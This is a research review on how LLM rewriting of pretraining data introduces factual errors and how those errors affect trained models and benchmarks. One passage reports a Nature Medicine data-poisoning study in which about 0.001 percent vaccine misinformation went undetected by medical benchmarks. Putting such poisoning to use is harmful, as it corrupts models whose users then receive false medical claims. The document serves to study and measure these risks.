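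One of the paper's examples contains an error that a check on names can miss. According to the source, many people treasured the American militia system because it deprived the government of an excuse to keep a standing army. A rewriter that had already been trained for faithfulness turned this into a question about which system people "criticized" for depriving the government of that excuse. The answer, "The militia system", is the right name, but the question reverses people's opinion of the system, and a model trained on the pair will learn the reversed version. The paper describes all the outputs in this example as grounded in the source.

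### False statements in freely written documents

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, estimated how many documents contain false statements, whereas the measurements above compare a rewrite with its source. Their method is similar to rewriting but looser. They paired web documents on similar subjects and trained a model with 3 billion parameters to produce the second document of each pair from the first. The model then wrote new documents related to single web documents, with no instructions about what to keep.

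One of their sources is a customer's guide to coffeehouses in San Diego. The writer says Café Lestat has good beans but complains that its average baristas can't make an excellent espresso. In one of the documents the model wrote from this guide, Café Lestat is "by far" a stand-out and its baristas are amazing. The document also says that the city has just under 100 coffee shops, almost half of them on a single avenue, a claim that doesn't appear in the printed part of the guide.

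Yang and colleagues estimated error rates by running a judge model on 10,000 documents from each of three sets: real web pages, documents from a smaller experiment that started from 10 billion tokens of web text, and documents from a larger one that started from 50 billion. The judge model first assessed whether a document made checkable claims, which excludes private diaries and pure opinion, for example. It then assessed whether those claims were true. The last column is calculated from the others. All figures are percentages.

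| Documents | Nothing to check | No error found | Error found | Error found, among checkable documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real web pages | 31.44 | 66.74 | 1.81 | 2.6 |
| Synthetic, smaller experiment | 34.43 | 50.47 | 15.09 | 23.0 |
| Synthetic, larger experiment | 31.91 | 59.43 | 8.65 | 12.7 |

The row for real web pages provides a baseline for the synthetic text, which is needed because the web also contains many errors. The judge found errors in synthetic documents about eight times as often as in real ones in the smaller experiment, and almost five times as often in the larger. The real pages came from a filtered collection with duplicates removed, so their error rate of 1.81 percent may be lower than that of the web as a whole.

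The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparison. The judge receives only the document, so it has to rely on what it learned in training. False claims about obscure subjects could pass as true or end up in the "nothing to check" column.

The errors that Yang and colleagues print also include an apparent false alarm. A synthetic article about glue describes the brand UHU as owned by a company in the Netherlands, which is listed as an error on the grounds that UHU is based in Germany. But the article gives the location of the owner, not the brand. The same article has two other listed errors, so it would probably have failed the test anyway. It would also have counted only once, because the test treats a document with one error the same as a document with ten.

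These rates don't transfer well to paraphrasing, because this model has to make up most of a new document, whereas a paraphraser is given the facts. In a separate check of 1,000 documents from each experiment, a judge found that 25.6 percent of those from the smaller experiment weren't on the same topic as their source, compared with 7.8 percent from the larger. The results are more relevant to permissive prompts, such as those that have a model continue a page or develop it into a textbook section.

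### What happens when models rewrite the same text repeatedly

Some training documents go through a model more than once, such as the pages that NVIDIA translated and then rephrased. A developer may also crawl a web page that another developer's model wrote, then rewrite it with a model. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested how errors accumulate in such chains.

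In the main experiments, models translated short English texts into another language and back 100 times. There were 150 texts each from news articles, book summaries and film scripts. The experiments measured factual loss with FActScore, which splits a text into single claims and has a judge model check each one. The judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checked the claims against the original text, so the score is a form of precision.

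The paper's example of a chain starts with a news story about a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, repeatedly translated the story into Thai and back. After two rounds, the slabs had become one stone slab, the car was damaged instead of written off, and its value was "up to £50,000". In the version after ten rounds, a bus had been fined $50,000 because a large rock fell off it. The car's value had become the amount of the fine, in dollars instead of pounds. By the hundredth round, the story was about a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation after a large rock hit it and caused an explosion.

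Any single rewrite might introduce changes like those in the first two rounds. They matter more in a chain because each version is the only source for the next. Once the word "slabs" is gone, the model cannot recover it, and "a large rock" is then a fair description of a stone slab. A text can move far from the original even if each version stays fairly close to the one before it.

How fast facts are lost depends heavily on the task. On news articles, Llama lost facts between four and five times as fast through Thai as through French, on average, and a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral lost them more than five times as fast. When the two models took random turns translating through French, Thai, Chinese and German in every round, the average score fell to 0.054 after ten rounds, or 50 translations of each text, meaning that the original still supported only about one claim in twenty.

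Rephrasing in English is closer to what developers do. Mohamed and colleagues tested this on a smaller scale, using 30 news articles and a prompt that told the models to preserve the full meaning. The articles lost facts more steadily, and the scores were still falling after 100 rounds. Llama did best on its own. Adding Mistral made the results worse, and adding Gemma, Google's 9-billion-parameter model, made them worse again. These results justify some caution about training data rewritten by one company's model and then another's, but 30 articles is a small sample, and training documents are unlikely to go through 100 rewrites.

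The team also tested temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word. With the temperature close to zero, Llama's score on the French translation task dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed about the same. At 1.0, the highest setting they tried, the score fell fastest and kept falling. Developers of training data tend to want variety, which favours a high temperature. RePro, SynPro and Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining all generated their text at 1.0, and Yu and Xiong took that setting from ReWire. RePro and SynPro also instruct the model to stay close to the source, which the high temperature makes harder.

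Llama also kept more facts when the translation prompt included an instruction not to add, omit or modify details than when the prompt only asked for a translation.

### Why the rates can't be combined

These results measure different things, so they can't be averaged into one error rate for rewritten text. Each method catches some kinds of error and misses others.

| Measure | Additions | Contradictions | Omissions | Errors copied from the source |
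|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-point recall (RePro) | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Question-and-answer judge (SynPro) | Caught | Caught | Missed | Unclear |
| Name check (SynPro) | Caught if they contain a new name | Caught if they contain a new name | Missed | Missed |
| FActScore against the original text | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Fact check of the document alone (Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining) | Caught if false | Caught if false | Missed | Caught |

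"Caught" means the method is designed to detect the error, though the judge may still miss it. Only key-point recall detects omissions, and it is the only one of the five methods that ignores additions completely, so no method in the table covers all three kinds of departure from a source.

The units also differ. RePro's 95 percent is a share of key points in the source, SynPro's 96.1 percent is a share of questions and answers, and the 8.65 percent for Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining is a share of whole documents. RePro and SynPro may differ in faithfulness despite their similar percentages, because RePro's figure doesn't count additions and SynPro's doesn't count missing facts.

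All five methods also rely on software judges to find the errors. People make mistakes too, but a sample they had checked against the sources would show how many real errors each judge misses and how many false ones it reports. Without such a sample, a difference of a few percentage points between two systems could come from the judges' mistakes.

### Do larger rewriters make fewer errors?

Most of these rates come from models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Small models are a realistic choice for rewriting trillions of tokens, and Yu and Xiong cite a finding by Niklaus and colleagues that about 1 billion parameters is a "sweet spot" for a rewriter. But many developers use larger models, and none of these experiments varied the rewriter's size alone.

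The existing comparisons give conflicting results. RePro's rewriter, with at most 4 billion parameters, kept more key points than WRAP's 7-billion-parameter rewriter or ReWire's 70-billion-parameter one. That result reflects RePro's training and prompt more than model size, since ReWire's prompt gives its model much more freedom.

The untrained models behind RePro and SynPro can be compared more closely, because Yu and Xiong gave both almost the same paraphrasing prompt. They measured each rewrite's similarity to its source with BERTScore, which compares the vectors of the words in two texts. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.69 and the 1-billion-parameter model 0.68. This is only weak evidence that the smaller model paraphrases about as faithfully, because the documents came from different collections and BERTScore is coarse in the same way as the WRAP team's vector measure.

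When Mohamed and colleagues added Gemma to a chain of translations, the texts lost facts more slowly. They suggest this is because Gemma has 1 to 2 billion more parameters than the other models. But adding Gemma to the rephrasing chains had the opposite effect, so its size can't be the whole explanation.

Training seems to matter at least as much. Both of Yang and colleagues' experiments used models with 3 billion parameters, yet the share of documents with factual errors was 43 percent lower in the larger experiment, where the model had learned from more text. A more knowledgeable model should make fewer false additions, but it won't necessarily be more faithful, because it also has more to add and more reasons to correct its source. Such corrections are the "harmful factuality hallucination" that Li and colleagues found more often in some larger models.

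The most useful missing number is how often the questions and answers in Nemotron-CC are faithful to their sources, which Su and colleagues did not measure. SynPro's untrained model was faithful about a third of the time using an adapted version of the Nemotron-CC prompt. NVIDIA's rewriter was twelve times as large and would probably do much better.

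## What do the errors do to a model trained on them?

The error rates don't measure how much harm the errors do. A model that trains on a wrong date may repeat it, or it may learn the right date from other documents. The outcome depends on how often the false and true versions appear, how rare the fact is, and whether the errors are consistent with one another.

### How a false statement competes with a true one

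Each pretraining document slightly shifts the probabilities a model gives to possible next words, so *Layer of Truth* (2025) defines a model's "belief" about a fact as its preference between a true and a false ending to the same prompt. If a corpus contains "The bridge opened in 1932" nine times and "The bridge opened in 1935" once, a model that merely copies these frequencies will give 1932 a probability of about 90 percent and usually answer correctly.

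The web already contains both true and false versions of the same claims. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites a finding that 25 percent of unambiguous factual questions typed into Google bring up conflicting evidence.

Rare facts are more exposed than common ones. A wrong date for the start of the First World War has to compete with the right date on a huge number of pages, but the opening date of a provincial bridge may appear on only one. Rare facts can even lose when the corpus contains no false statement at all. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, give the example of a corpus that mentions Brand A's red shoes 1,000 times as often as Brand B's blue ones. Training then rewards the model for increasing this sum:

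*ξ*₁ × P(red | Brand A shoes) + *ξ*₂ × P(blue | Brand B shoes)

Here *ξ*₁ and *ξ*₂ are the numbers of times the two facts appear. Because *ξ*₁ is much larger, the model can do well by ignoring the brand and predicting red for all shoes. Liu and colleagues attribute factual errors more to this imbalance than to false training data.

Results on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects, suggest that models learn many rare facts only weakly. Llama3-8B answered 23.7 percent of the questions correctly, but for 48.7 percent the right answer was among its most probable answers. So for about a quarter of the questions, the model gave the right answer a relatively high probability but ranked a wrong answer higher. A few extra false documents would presumably do the most damage to the model's recall of facts like these.

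Rewriting changes how often each version of a fact appears in the training data. Suppose a single page gives the bridge's opening date, and a developer makes four rewrites of it. If all four are right, the correct date appears five times, counting the original page. If three of them give the false date, 1935, that date appears three times and the correct one only twice.

Developers often train models on a rewritten page without the original. Most of the rewrites that ReWire selected came from pages that normal filtering would have discarded, so a corpus built this way usually lacks the originals. When a rewrite contains an invented detail, the correct one appears in the corpus only if another website gives it.

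### Random errors and consistent errors

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether errors do more harm when they are consistent with one another. In the main experiment, small models trained from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one corpus, while in the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

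Comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution would have been misleading. If a problem has ten possible errors and the model can't predict which one it will see, it may give the correct solution 50 percent of the probability and each error 5 percent. The correct solution then beats any single error easily, although the model has no preference for truth. Krestnikov therefore compared it with all the possible errors together:

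share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error))

A model that only copies the training frequencies scores 50 percent. The table gives results for the main experiment's largest model, which had 86 million parameters.

| Errors in the training text | Correct solution's share | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.0% | 52.8% |
| One false rule per problem type | 48.8% | 35.5% |

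The model slightly preferred the truth when the errors were random. When they were consistent, it preferred the truth in less than 50 percent of cases, which Krestnikov attributes to the wrong solutions being shorter. Three smaller models showed no preference for the truth on this corpus even when the errors were random.

The gap is wider for solved problems because the models wrote out their most probable answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 50 percent will write it if the other 50 percent is split evenly among ten wrong answers, but may not if a single wrong answer has all of it. Scattered errors can therefore do less harm in practice, even if the model gives them as much total probability as it would give a single wrong answer.

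The models' preference for consistent errors grew quickly once those errors outnumbered correct solutions. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the same false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72 percent of comparisons, and at 80 percent they preferred it in 90 percent. Random errors had less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, the models still gave the correct one 36.1 percent of the probability, more than the 20 percent its frequency would predict.

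Errors can escape this mild filtering without following one simple rule. In another test, a digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared in the training text, so a model could learn to predict the error. For models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share fell to between 43 and 45 percent. At least in the model for which Krestnikov reports the comparison in detail, the correct solution still beat the particular error used in training. The result may therefore reflect lower confidence in the truth more than a preference for the falsehood.

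Krestnikov also altered 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs by swapping names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered text preferred the original paragraph in only 46 to 49 percent of comparisons.

These results may not carry over to large models. Even within the experiments, models favored the truth over one consistent false rule, and Krestnikov can't fully explain why. The mathematical corpora also contained little that could expose an error indirectly. In a real corpus, a false date for a treaty might conflict with the careers of the people who signed it, which could help a large model learn the right date.

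### Why one rewriter's errors may agree

People often make different mistakes because they have different memories and habits. One writer misremembers a year, another mistypes a name, and a third misreads a table. There are exceptions, such as popular myths.

A developer may use a single rewriter and prompt for billions of pages. If the rewriter has outdated knowledge or tends to drop qualifiers, it could make the same kind of error on many of them.

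A rewriter will repeat some errors and vary others. If it doesn't strongly favour any answer for a missing date, it may produce a different one each time at a high temperature. If it does strongly favour one, it will tend to repeat it. The argument in *PretrainRL* implies that rewriters favour common answers over rare ones. If so, a rewriter will often fill a gap with the same popular answer that the new model already tends to give, and the new model is most likely to learn that kind of error.

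This is an inference from how language models work. The error counts for RePro, SynPro and Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining don't record whether the same false statement recurs in different documents. An error rate of 4 percent could mean millions of unrelated errors, or a much smaller set of false statements repeated many times.

Rewriting each page with several prompts repeats errors in another way. A faithful rewriter copies a misprint into a paraphrase, a list and a set of questions, so one author's mistake appears in several documents.

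### Adding false statements on purpose

The most direct way to measure the harm is to put known falsehoods into a training corpus. Alber, Yang and colleagues did this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They had a language model write articles containing medical misinformation, replaced part of an open training corpus called the Pile with these articles, and trained models on the result. Clinicians then checked the models' output for harmful statements without knowing which model had written which text.

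In one experiment, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with misinformation about vaccines. This took about 2,000 articles and increased the harmful content that the models wrote by 4.8 percent. The corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. In experiments with more misinformation, the models also wrote more harmful text about medical subjects that the false articles hadn't covered.

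The dose of 0.001 percent isn't directly comparable with the much higher error rates for rewriting. The false articles all concerned one subject, and vaccines account for only a small part of the Pile, so the false share of the text about vaccines was far higher than 0.001 percent. The attackers also wrote the articles to mislead. A rewriter's mistakes about bridges, burgers and coffeehouses are spread much more thinly across subjects. The experiment is a better guide to what happens when a rewriter repeats the same error about a subject with few other sources, where a small number of documents may be enough to affect the model.

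False training text can also affect a model that still gives the right answer when asked directly. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compared models trained on false documents with models trained on matching true ones. The models answered factual questions and played a game, Guess the Capital, in which their choice of card depended on their factual knowledge. For some facts, the models trained on false documents still answered direct questions correctly, but their choices in the game shifted towards the false answers. Accuracy in the game fell by more than this shift could explain.

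A second experiment used a misleading claim from Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Models trained on the false posts generated text stating that people had been arrested for arson, even when the text no longer repeated the inflated number of arrests. Tian and Rizoiu then varied the number and the wording separately. The misleading wording still led models to generate the claim that there had been arrests when the number in the training text stayed at 24.

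This result matters for rewriting because many of a rewriter's changes alter the words around a fact but not the fact itself. RePro copied every figure for the Gallipoli deaths correctly but called them "casualties". Checking the numbers would not reveal this error, but a model could still learn the wrong meaning from it. However, the bushfire experiment used deliberately misleading posts on one subject, so it doesn't show how strongly a model would pick up an occasional poor word choice.

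### Tracing errors back to the training data

Researchers can also work backwards from a model's errors. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models and used programs, reference databases and other models to check them. They then searched large training corpora for some of the false statements and sorted the errors into three types:

- Type A: the correct fact was in the corpus, but the model still got it wrong.
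- Type B: a false fact was in the corpus, or the model took a fact out of context.
- Type C: the corpus contained neither the correct fact nor the false one.

The likely source of the errors varied by subject. Models wrote programs that relied on nonexistent software packages, and the names of those packages often appeared in the corpora, which makes these errors Type B. When models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the corpora often contained the correct information, which points to Type A.

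The senators example is a reason not to blame every error on false training data. The package names are better evidence that models repeat their training text, but finding a name in a corpus doesn't prove that its presence there caused the error. The name could come from someone's private code, where it is correct, and become wrong only when the model recommends it to somebody else. The model might also have produced a plausible name without learning it from that document. For models whose training data is secret, such as GPT-4, a public corpus is only a substitute for the text they were trained on.

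Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber (2024) ran a more controlled experiment on a different task in *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction*. Relation extraction means reading a text and listing its facts in a fixed form, such as "Ted – lives in – New York". The models learned from texts paired with lists of facts. In this research, a "hallucination" is a fact that appears in the text but not in its list. This can happen when a language model writes the text from the list and adds something.

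The researchers imitated this problem by deleting one fact from every list that had at least two, without changing the texts. This removed 28.1 percent of the facts. A model trained on the complete lists found 93.0 percent of the facts in the test texts, while one trained on the shortened lists found 73.9 percent. The second model had learned to overlook facts but didn't invent many more, as its precision was 91.4 percent, compared with 93.1 percent for the first.

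In a comparison on longer documents, the fall was larger, from 68.8 to 29.6 percent, but the comparison used two existing datasets that may have differed in other ways. Additions of a kind the model was not supposed to extract had little effect in either direction.

None of the "hallucinations" in the deletion experiment was a false statement about the world. The closest parallel in rewritten data is a passage with questions and answers attached, as in Nemotron-CC. If the answers regularly ignore or contradict the passage, a model might learn to give answers that the passage doesn't support, in addition to learning the false answers themselves. Rogulsky and colleagues' results make that risk plausible, but they trained specialised extraction models on labelled examples, which is very different from pretraining.

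### Removing the faithfulness rewards

The experiments closest to actual rewriting are ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system to find out what it contributes. Yu and Xiong pretrained a 400-million-parameter model on text from the version of RePro without faithfulness rewards. They did the same for SynPro in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*.

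| Training text | RePro, average of 22 tasks | SynPro, average of 9 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages only | 0.1899 | 0.4675 |
| With rewrites, no faithfulness rewards | 0.1946 | 0.4849 |
| With rewrites, all rewards | 0.2166 | 0.5027 |

The columns use different scales. SynPro's figures are ordinary accuracy, while RePro's are adjusted so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1.

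Faithfulness rewards clearly helped in both cases. But the less faithful rewrites still produced better models than the original pages alone, so their benefits outweighed any harm from their errors on these tests.

For RePro, the rewards are a reason to doubt that false facts explain the gap between the last two rows. A rewrite earns all three rewards if its BERTScore similarity to the source is at least 0.65, it keeps the source's formatting, and it is no more than 25 percent longer. None of these conditions tests factual accuracy, so a rewrite that changes 1932 to 1935 would probably earn all three rewards.

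Similarity, formatting and length all drifted during training when Yu and Xiong removed the rewards. The new model therefore trained on text that differed in several ways, any of which could have lowered its score.

The individual task scores are also evidence against false facts as the main cause. If the new model had learned many falsehoods, its scores on the five tests of world knowledge should have fallen most, but their average fell only from 0.2115 to 0.2038. Those tests make up almost a quarter of the 22 tasks but account for about 8 percent of the total drop in scores. Three tests of commonsense reasoning account for 38 percent, and their average fell from 0.2845 to 0.2236. However, a 400-million-parameter model stores relatively few facts, so its scores on the knowledge tests may have had little room to fall.

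ReWire is another reason for caution, because its rewrites add far more unsupported material than RePro's, yet models trained with them did slightly better on world knowledge, scoring 0.2125 against 0.2115 at 400 million parameters and 0.3119 against 0.3030 at 1.4 billion. ReWire used a much larger rewriter, and many of its additions are probably true, so the models may have learned useful facts that weren't in the source pages. Yu and Xiong also took ReWire's text from its published dataset, which came from a different sample of pages, so the difference in scores may not come from the rewriting alone.

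SynPro's ablation comes closer to testing the effect of factual errors. It removed a reward that depended on comparing questions and answers with the source, and many more pairs were unfaithful as a result. Yet the model trained on this data scored about a third of a percentage point higher on two science tests, ARC-Easy and SciQ, though it scored 3.3 points lower on ARC-Challenge, a harder science test.

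The largest drop was on CommonsenseQA, from 38.8 to 32.0 percent, which accounts for about 42 percent of the total loss. But removing the reward for good writing while keeping the one for faithfulness also reduced that score to 32.0 percent, and lowered the nine-task average even more, to 0.4792. A drop on CommonsenseQA is therefore not a reliable sign of false facts in the training data.

SynPro's rewriter with no special training was even less faithful than the one trained without the faithfulness reward, but the new model's average was almost the same, at 0.4848. This also suggests that the average is a poor measure of how many false statements a model has learned. It doesn't prove that faithfulness is unimportant, because the two rewriters also differed in writing quality and in how well they targeted gaps in the new model's knowledge.

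SynPro's ablation also removed the rewards for paraphrases, which set the same limits on similarity, formatting and length as RePro's and affect how varied the training text is. In a test on 500 documents, 99.2 percent of the full system's paraphrases stayed in the same broad cluster of meaning as their originals, compared with 42.2 percent for the untrained rewriter. The untrained rewriter's text was also more predictable and had fewer of the unusual passages found in human writing. Losing that variety could hurt a model even if every sentence in its training text was true.

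### When later rewriters learn from earlier rewrites

The effects could grow if developers use models trained on rewritten text to rewrite the next corpus. Rewriting from the original pages each time avoids the cumulative losses that Mohamed and colleagues found in chains of translations, but the rewriter can still introduce errors it learned in training. If it learned the false date of 1935 for the bridge's opening, it might add that date to a page that doesn't give one, or "correct" a page that says 1932. A judge model with the same training may approve the change.

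Yu and Xiong summarise earlier research which found that models deteriorate rapidly when each one trains on the previous one's output. This is called model collapse. One explanation is that synthetic text loses uncommon knowledge. That would be especially bad for rare facts, because each true version that disappears leaves fewer to outweigh a false one.

SynPro has two safeguards against collapse. It rewrote the original pages in each of three rounds, and it kept the originals and all earlier rewrites in the training set. When the researchers kept only the latest rewrites, the new model's average score fell from 0.5027 to 0.4927.

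They also tried building the rewriter from their own 400-million-parameter model instead of an outside one, and the average benchmark score was 0.4979, still well above the 0.4675 for original pages alone. This is encouraging for developers who want a model to help produce its own training data. But that model had been pretrained only on original pages, so it had no errors from an earlier rewriter to pass on. The experiment also did not track individual false statements from one model to the next.

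## Would the usual evaluations reveal the damage?

Developers rarely check whether a trained model has learned individual false statements from its training documents. They usually judge a rewritten corpus by training a model on it and comparing its benchmark scores with those of a model trained on ordinary web pages. This comparison would probably reveal severe damage, but it is unlikely to reveal that a few percent of the facts are wrong. Many of the benchmarks depend on abilities other than factual knowledge, and the effect on the rest is smaller than the random variation in their scores.

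### What developers test

Nguyen and colleagues evaluated ReWire mainly with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from school mathematics to professional law, and with an average over 22 other benchmarks. Niklaus and colleagues used 12 benchmarks for FinePhrase, their dataset of web pages rewritten as tables, math problems, tutorials and FAQs. Moonshot AI used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to test rephrased wiki text for the trillion-parameter model described in *Kimi K2* (2025).

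| Corpus | Abilities tested | Tests that rely mostly on remembered facts |
|---|---|---|
| ReWire | Broad mix, with extra tests of truthfulness and knowledge | MMLU, Jeopardy, TriviaQA and a few others |
| RePro | Commonsense, language, reading, symbolic problems, knowledge | 5 of 22 |
| FinePhrase | Knowledge, reading, reasoning, language, mathematics, tables | 3 of 12 |
| Kimi K2's rephrased wiki text | Factual recall | SimpleQA |

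None of these tests takes its questions from the pages that the rewriter changed.

Rewriting can raise the scores a great deal. The next table compares models trained only on the best tenth of web pages with models trained on those pages plus the best tenth of ReWire's rewrites. Guessing would score about 0.25 on MMLU and 0 on the 22-task average.

| Model | MMLU, web only | MMLU, with rewrites | 22 tasks, web only | 22 tasks, with rewrites |
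|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.266 | 0.268 | 0.289 | 0.299 |
| 3 billion | 0.251 | 0.285 | 0.362 | 0.364 |
| 7 billion | 0.326 | 0.447 | 0.420 | 0.445 |
| 7 billion, trained twice as long | 0.426 | 0.499 | 0.456 | 0.479 |

The 7-billion-parameter model gained 12 points on MMLU from the rewrites. Doubling the number of good web pages instead of adding rewrites raised its score by only 3 points, to 0.356. At 1 billion parameters, both models did little better than guessing, so MMLU couldn't show whether the rewrites had taught true facts or false ones. Many experiments on rewriting use models of about that size.

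### ReWire's test of truthfulness

In an appendix, Nguyen and colleagues address the risk that ReWire's rewrites contain hallucinations by testing their models on TruthfulQA and seven tests of world knowledge. When trained with the rewrites, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.543 on the knowledge tests, up from 0.513. On TruthfulQA, it ranked the true answer above all the false ones for 26.6 percent of questions, up from 23.4 percent. The 3-billion-parameter model also improved on both. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the rewrites made the models more truthful and knowledgeable.

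This is good evidence that ReWire didn't cause a large overall loss of common knowledge, but weaker evidence that the rewrites are accurate. MMLU is one of the seven knowledge tests. If all seven count equally, the 12-point rise on MMLU accounts for more than half of the 3-point rise in the average, so the appendix adds less to the main result than it seems to.

TruthfulQA is about popular myths, so it wouldn't detect an invented cooking time for turkey burgers. Scores on it can also change when the facts in the training text stay the same. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus that language models wrote from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, mostly as questions and answers with written reasoning. The developers trained a 600-million-parameter model on the full corpus and another on the same questions and answers without the reasoning. The first scored 42.6 percent on TruthfulQA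 and the second 33.5 percent, but their averages on five tests of factual recall differed by only half a point. The developers trained each model only once, but two models can evidently differ by 9 points on TruthfulQA while recalling about the same number of facts.

### How scores can rise on a flawed corpus

A training corpus can raise a benchmark score by resembling the test. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the question-and-answer part of Nemotron-CC. The model scored 0.380 on MMLU, compared with 0.251 for the model trained on filtered web pages and 0.285 for the one trained on the mix of web pages and ReWire's rewrites. Its 22-task average was 0.363, almost the same as the 0.362 for web pages alone. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the questions helped on MMLU because it is made of multiple-choice questions.

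Other gains come from tests that supply the facts, such as SQuAD v2, a reading test in which the model has to find the answer in a given passage. Niklaus and colleagues compared DCLM, a filtered web corpus, with rewrites by SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Averaged over FinePhrase's four formats, the rewrites raised the SQuAD v2 score by 17 points and the TriviaQA score by 3. SQuAD v2 accounts for about half of the improvement in the overall average. A model could make the entire SQuAD v2 gain while learning false dates, because the passage contains the right ones.

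FinePhrase's mathematical problems are the clearest case of models scoring well despite visible errors in their training text. Niklaus and colleagues checked 10,000 problems from each of six small rewriters. SmolLM2 had the worst arithmetic, with 57.3 percent of its equations correct, compared with 78.9 percent for Qwen 3. Almost a quarter of SmolLM2's supposed mathematical problems contained no digits. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites had the highest average score across the four formats, 16.55, compared with 14.49 for those trained on Qwen 3's.

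Even on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the models trained on SmolLM2's and Qwen 3's data scored almost the same, at 11.71 and 11.47 respectively. The researchers think SmolLM2's data worked better because it was more varied, whereas about three-quarters of Qwen 3's problems opened with the same heading. The wrong equations may still have done harm that the variety outweighed. GSM8K is also a poor test for such harm at this level of performance, because a model trained on DCLM, with no rewritten problems, scored nearly as high, at 10.87.

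An average can even move in the opposite direction from the most relevant test. When Niklaus and colleagues used larger versions of Google's Gemma 3 to write the mathematical problems, the GSM8K score rose steadily, from 12.36 with the 1-billion-parameter rewriter to 14.30 with the 27-billion-parameter one, but the overall average fell from 15.31 to 14.76. A developer who looked only at the average would have picked the smaller rewriter, even though its problems led to a lower GSM8K score.

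Knowledge scores have a different weakness. They can rise when a rewriter departs from its source. That may be why Yu and Xiong's models did better on world knowledge when trained on ReWire's text than on RePro's, although the two sets were rewritten from different pools of web pages.

A comparison within RePro avoids that problem. Training the rewriter to imitate GPT-4o before the usual training with rewards raised the new 400-million-parameter model's world-knowledge score from 0.2115 to 0.2163, but lowered its average over all 22 tasks from 0.2166 to 0.2082. Yu and Xiong suspect that the rewriter learned a style from GPT-4o's examples that helps with knowledge tests and hurts elsewhere. The gain is too small to prove much, but it fits the idea that what the rewriter adds can raise scores on a knowledge test.

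Multiple-choice tests can also hide a factual error that a model has learned. Suppose a faulty rewrite has taught a model that a bridge opened in 1935, when the right year is 1932. If a question offers 1890, 1911, 1932 and 1968, the model may choose 1932, the option closest to the date it learned. It is much more likely to answer incorrectly if 1935 is one of the options.

Rewritten text may also overlap with the tests. Niklaus and colleagues searched several corpora for documents that share a sequence of ten words with a benchmark item. They found about 1,900 such documents per billion tokens in ReWire's data and 365 in DCLM. Three-quarters of ReWire's matches came from two commonsense tests, HellaSwag and PIQA, so this overlap probably doesn't explain much of the gain on MMLU.

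### What Kimi K2's experiment measured

SimpleQA avoids several of these problems. Its 4,326 questions each have one short answer, and the model has to produce the answer without seeing any options or a passage. Moonshot AI started from an early checkpoint of Kimi K2, meaning a version saved partway through training, and trained it further on the same wiki text in three ways. *Kimi K2* gives these results:

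| Training text | Passes over the text | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rephrasing | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten different rephrasings | 1 | 28.94% |

Rephrasing clearly helped the model recall facts. One likely reason is that a model can memorise the wording of a sentence repeated ten times, but is more likely to learn the fact itself when the wording varies. But the experiment doesn't test careless rewriting, because Moonshot AI designed its prompts to keep the facts intact and compared the meaning of each rephrased passage with its source. For the larger collections used in the final model, it rephrased each text at most twice. The company still lists factual accuracy and hallucinations among the open problems with synthetic data.

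The rise from 23.76 to 27.39 percent is a net gain of about 157 correct answers. The model may have gained 157 and lost none, or gained 257 and lost 100. In the second case, rephrasing would have made the model miss almost a tenth of the questions it otherwise answered correctly. Rephrasing could therefore improve recall of most facts and corrupt a substantial minority, and the total score would not show the damage.

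Accuracy also scores wrong answers and refusals the same. At 27 percent accuracy, the model already fails on almost three-quarters of the questions. If a faulty rewrite turns "I don't know" into a confident falsehood on one of them, the score doesn't change. This matters most for obscure facts, which the model is least likely to have known and which are most exposed to errors in the training text. Reporting wrong answers and refusals separately would reveal some of this damage.

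### How small an error rate could SimpleQA detect?

Any score depends partly on which questions the test happens to contain. The standard error estimates how much the score would vary if the test had different questions of the same kind. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, it is:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.27 × 0.73 / 4,326) ≈ 0.007

The standard error of a single score is about 0.7 percentage points. If errors in the rewrites spoil one in a hundred of the facts that the model would otherwise have known, its score falls by 0.27 points from 27 percent, a loss of about 12 questions. This is less than half the standard error.

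The difference between two models' scores carries the uncertainty of both. If the scores were independent, its standard error would be about 0.95 points. Researchers commonly look for a difference of about two standard errors, or 1.9 points here. For the score to drop that much, the rewrites would have to spoil about 7 percent of the facts the model would otherwise have known. Even then, a general benefit from rephrasing could cancel out the drop.

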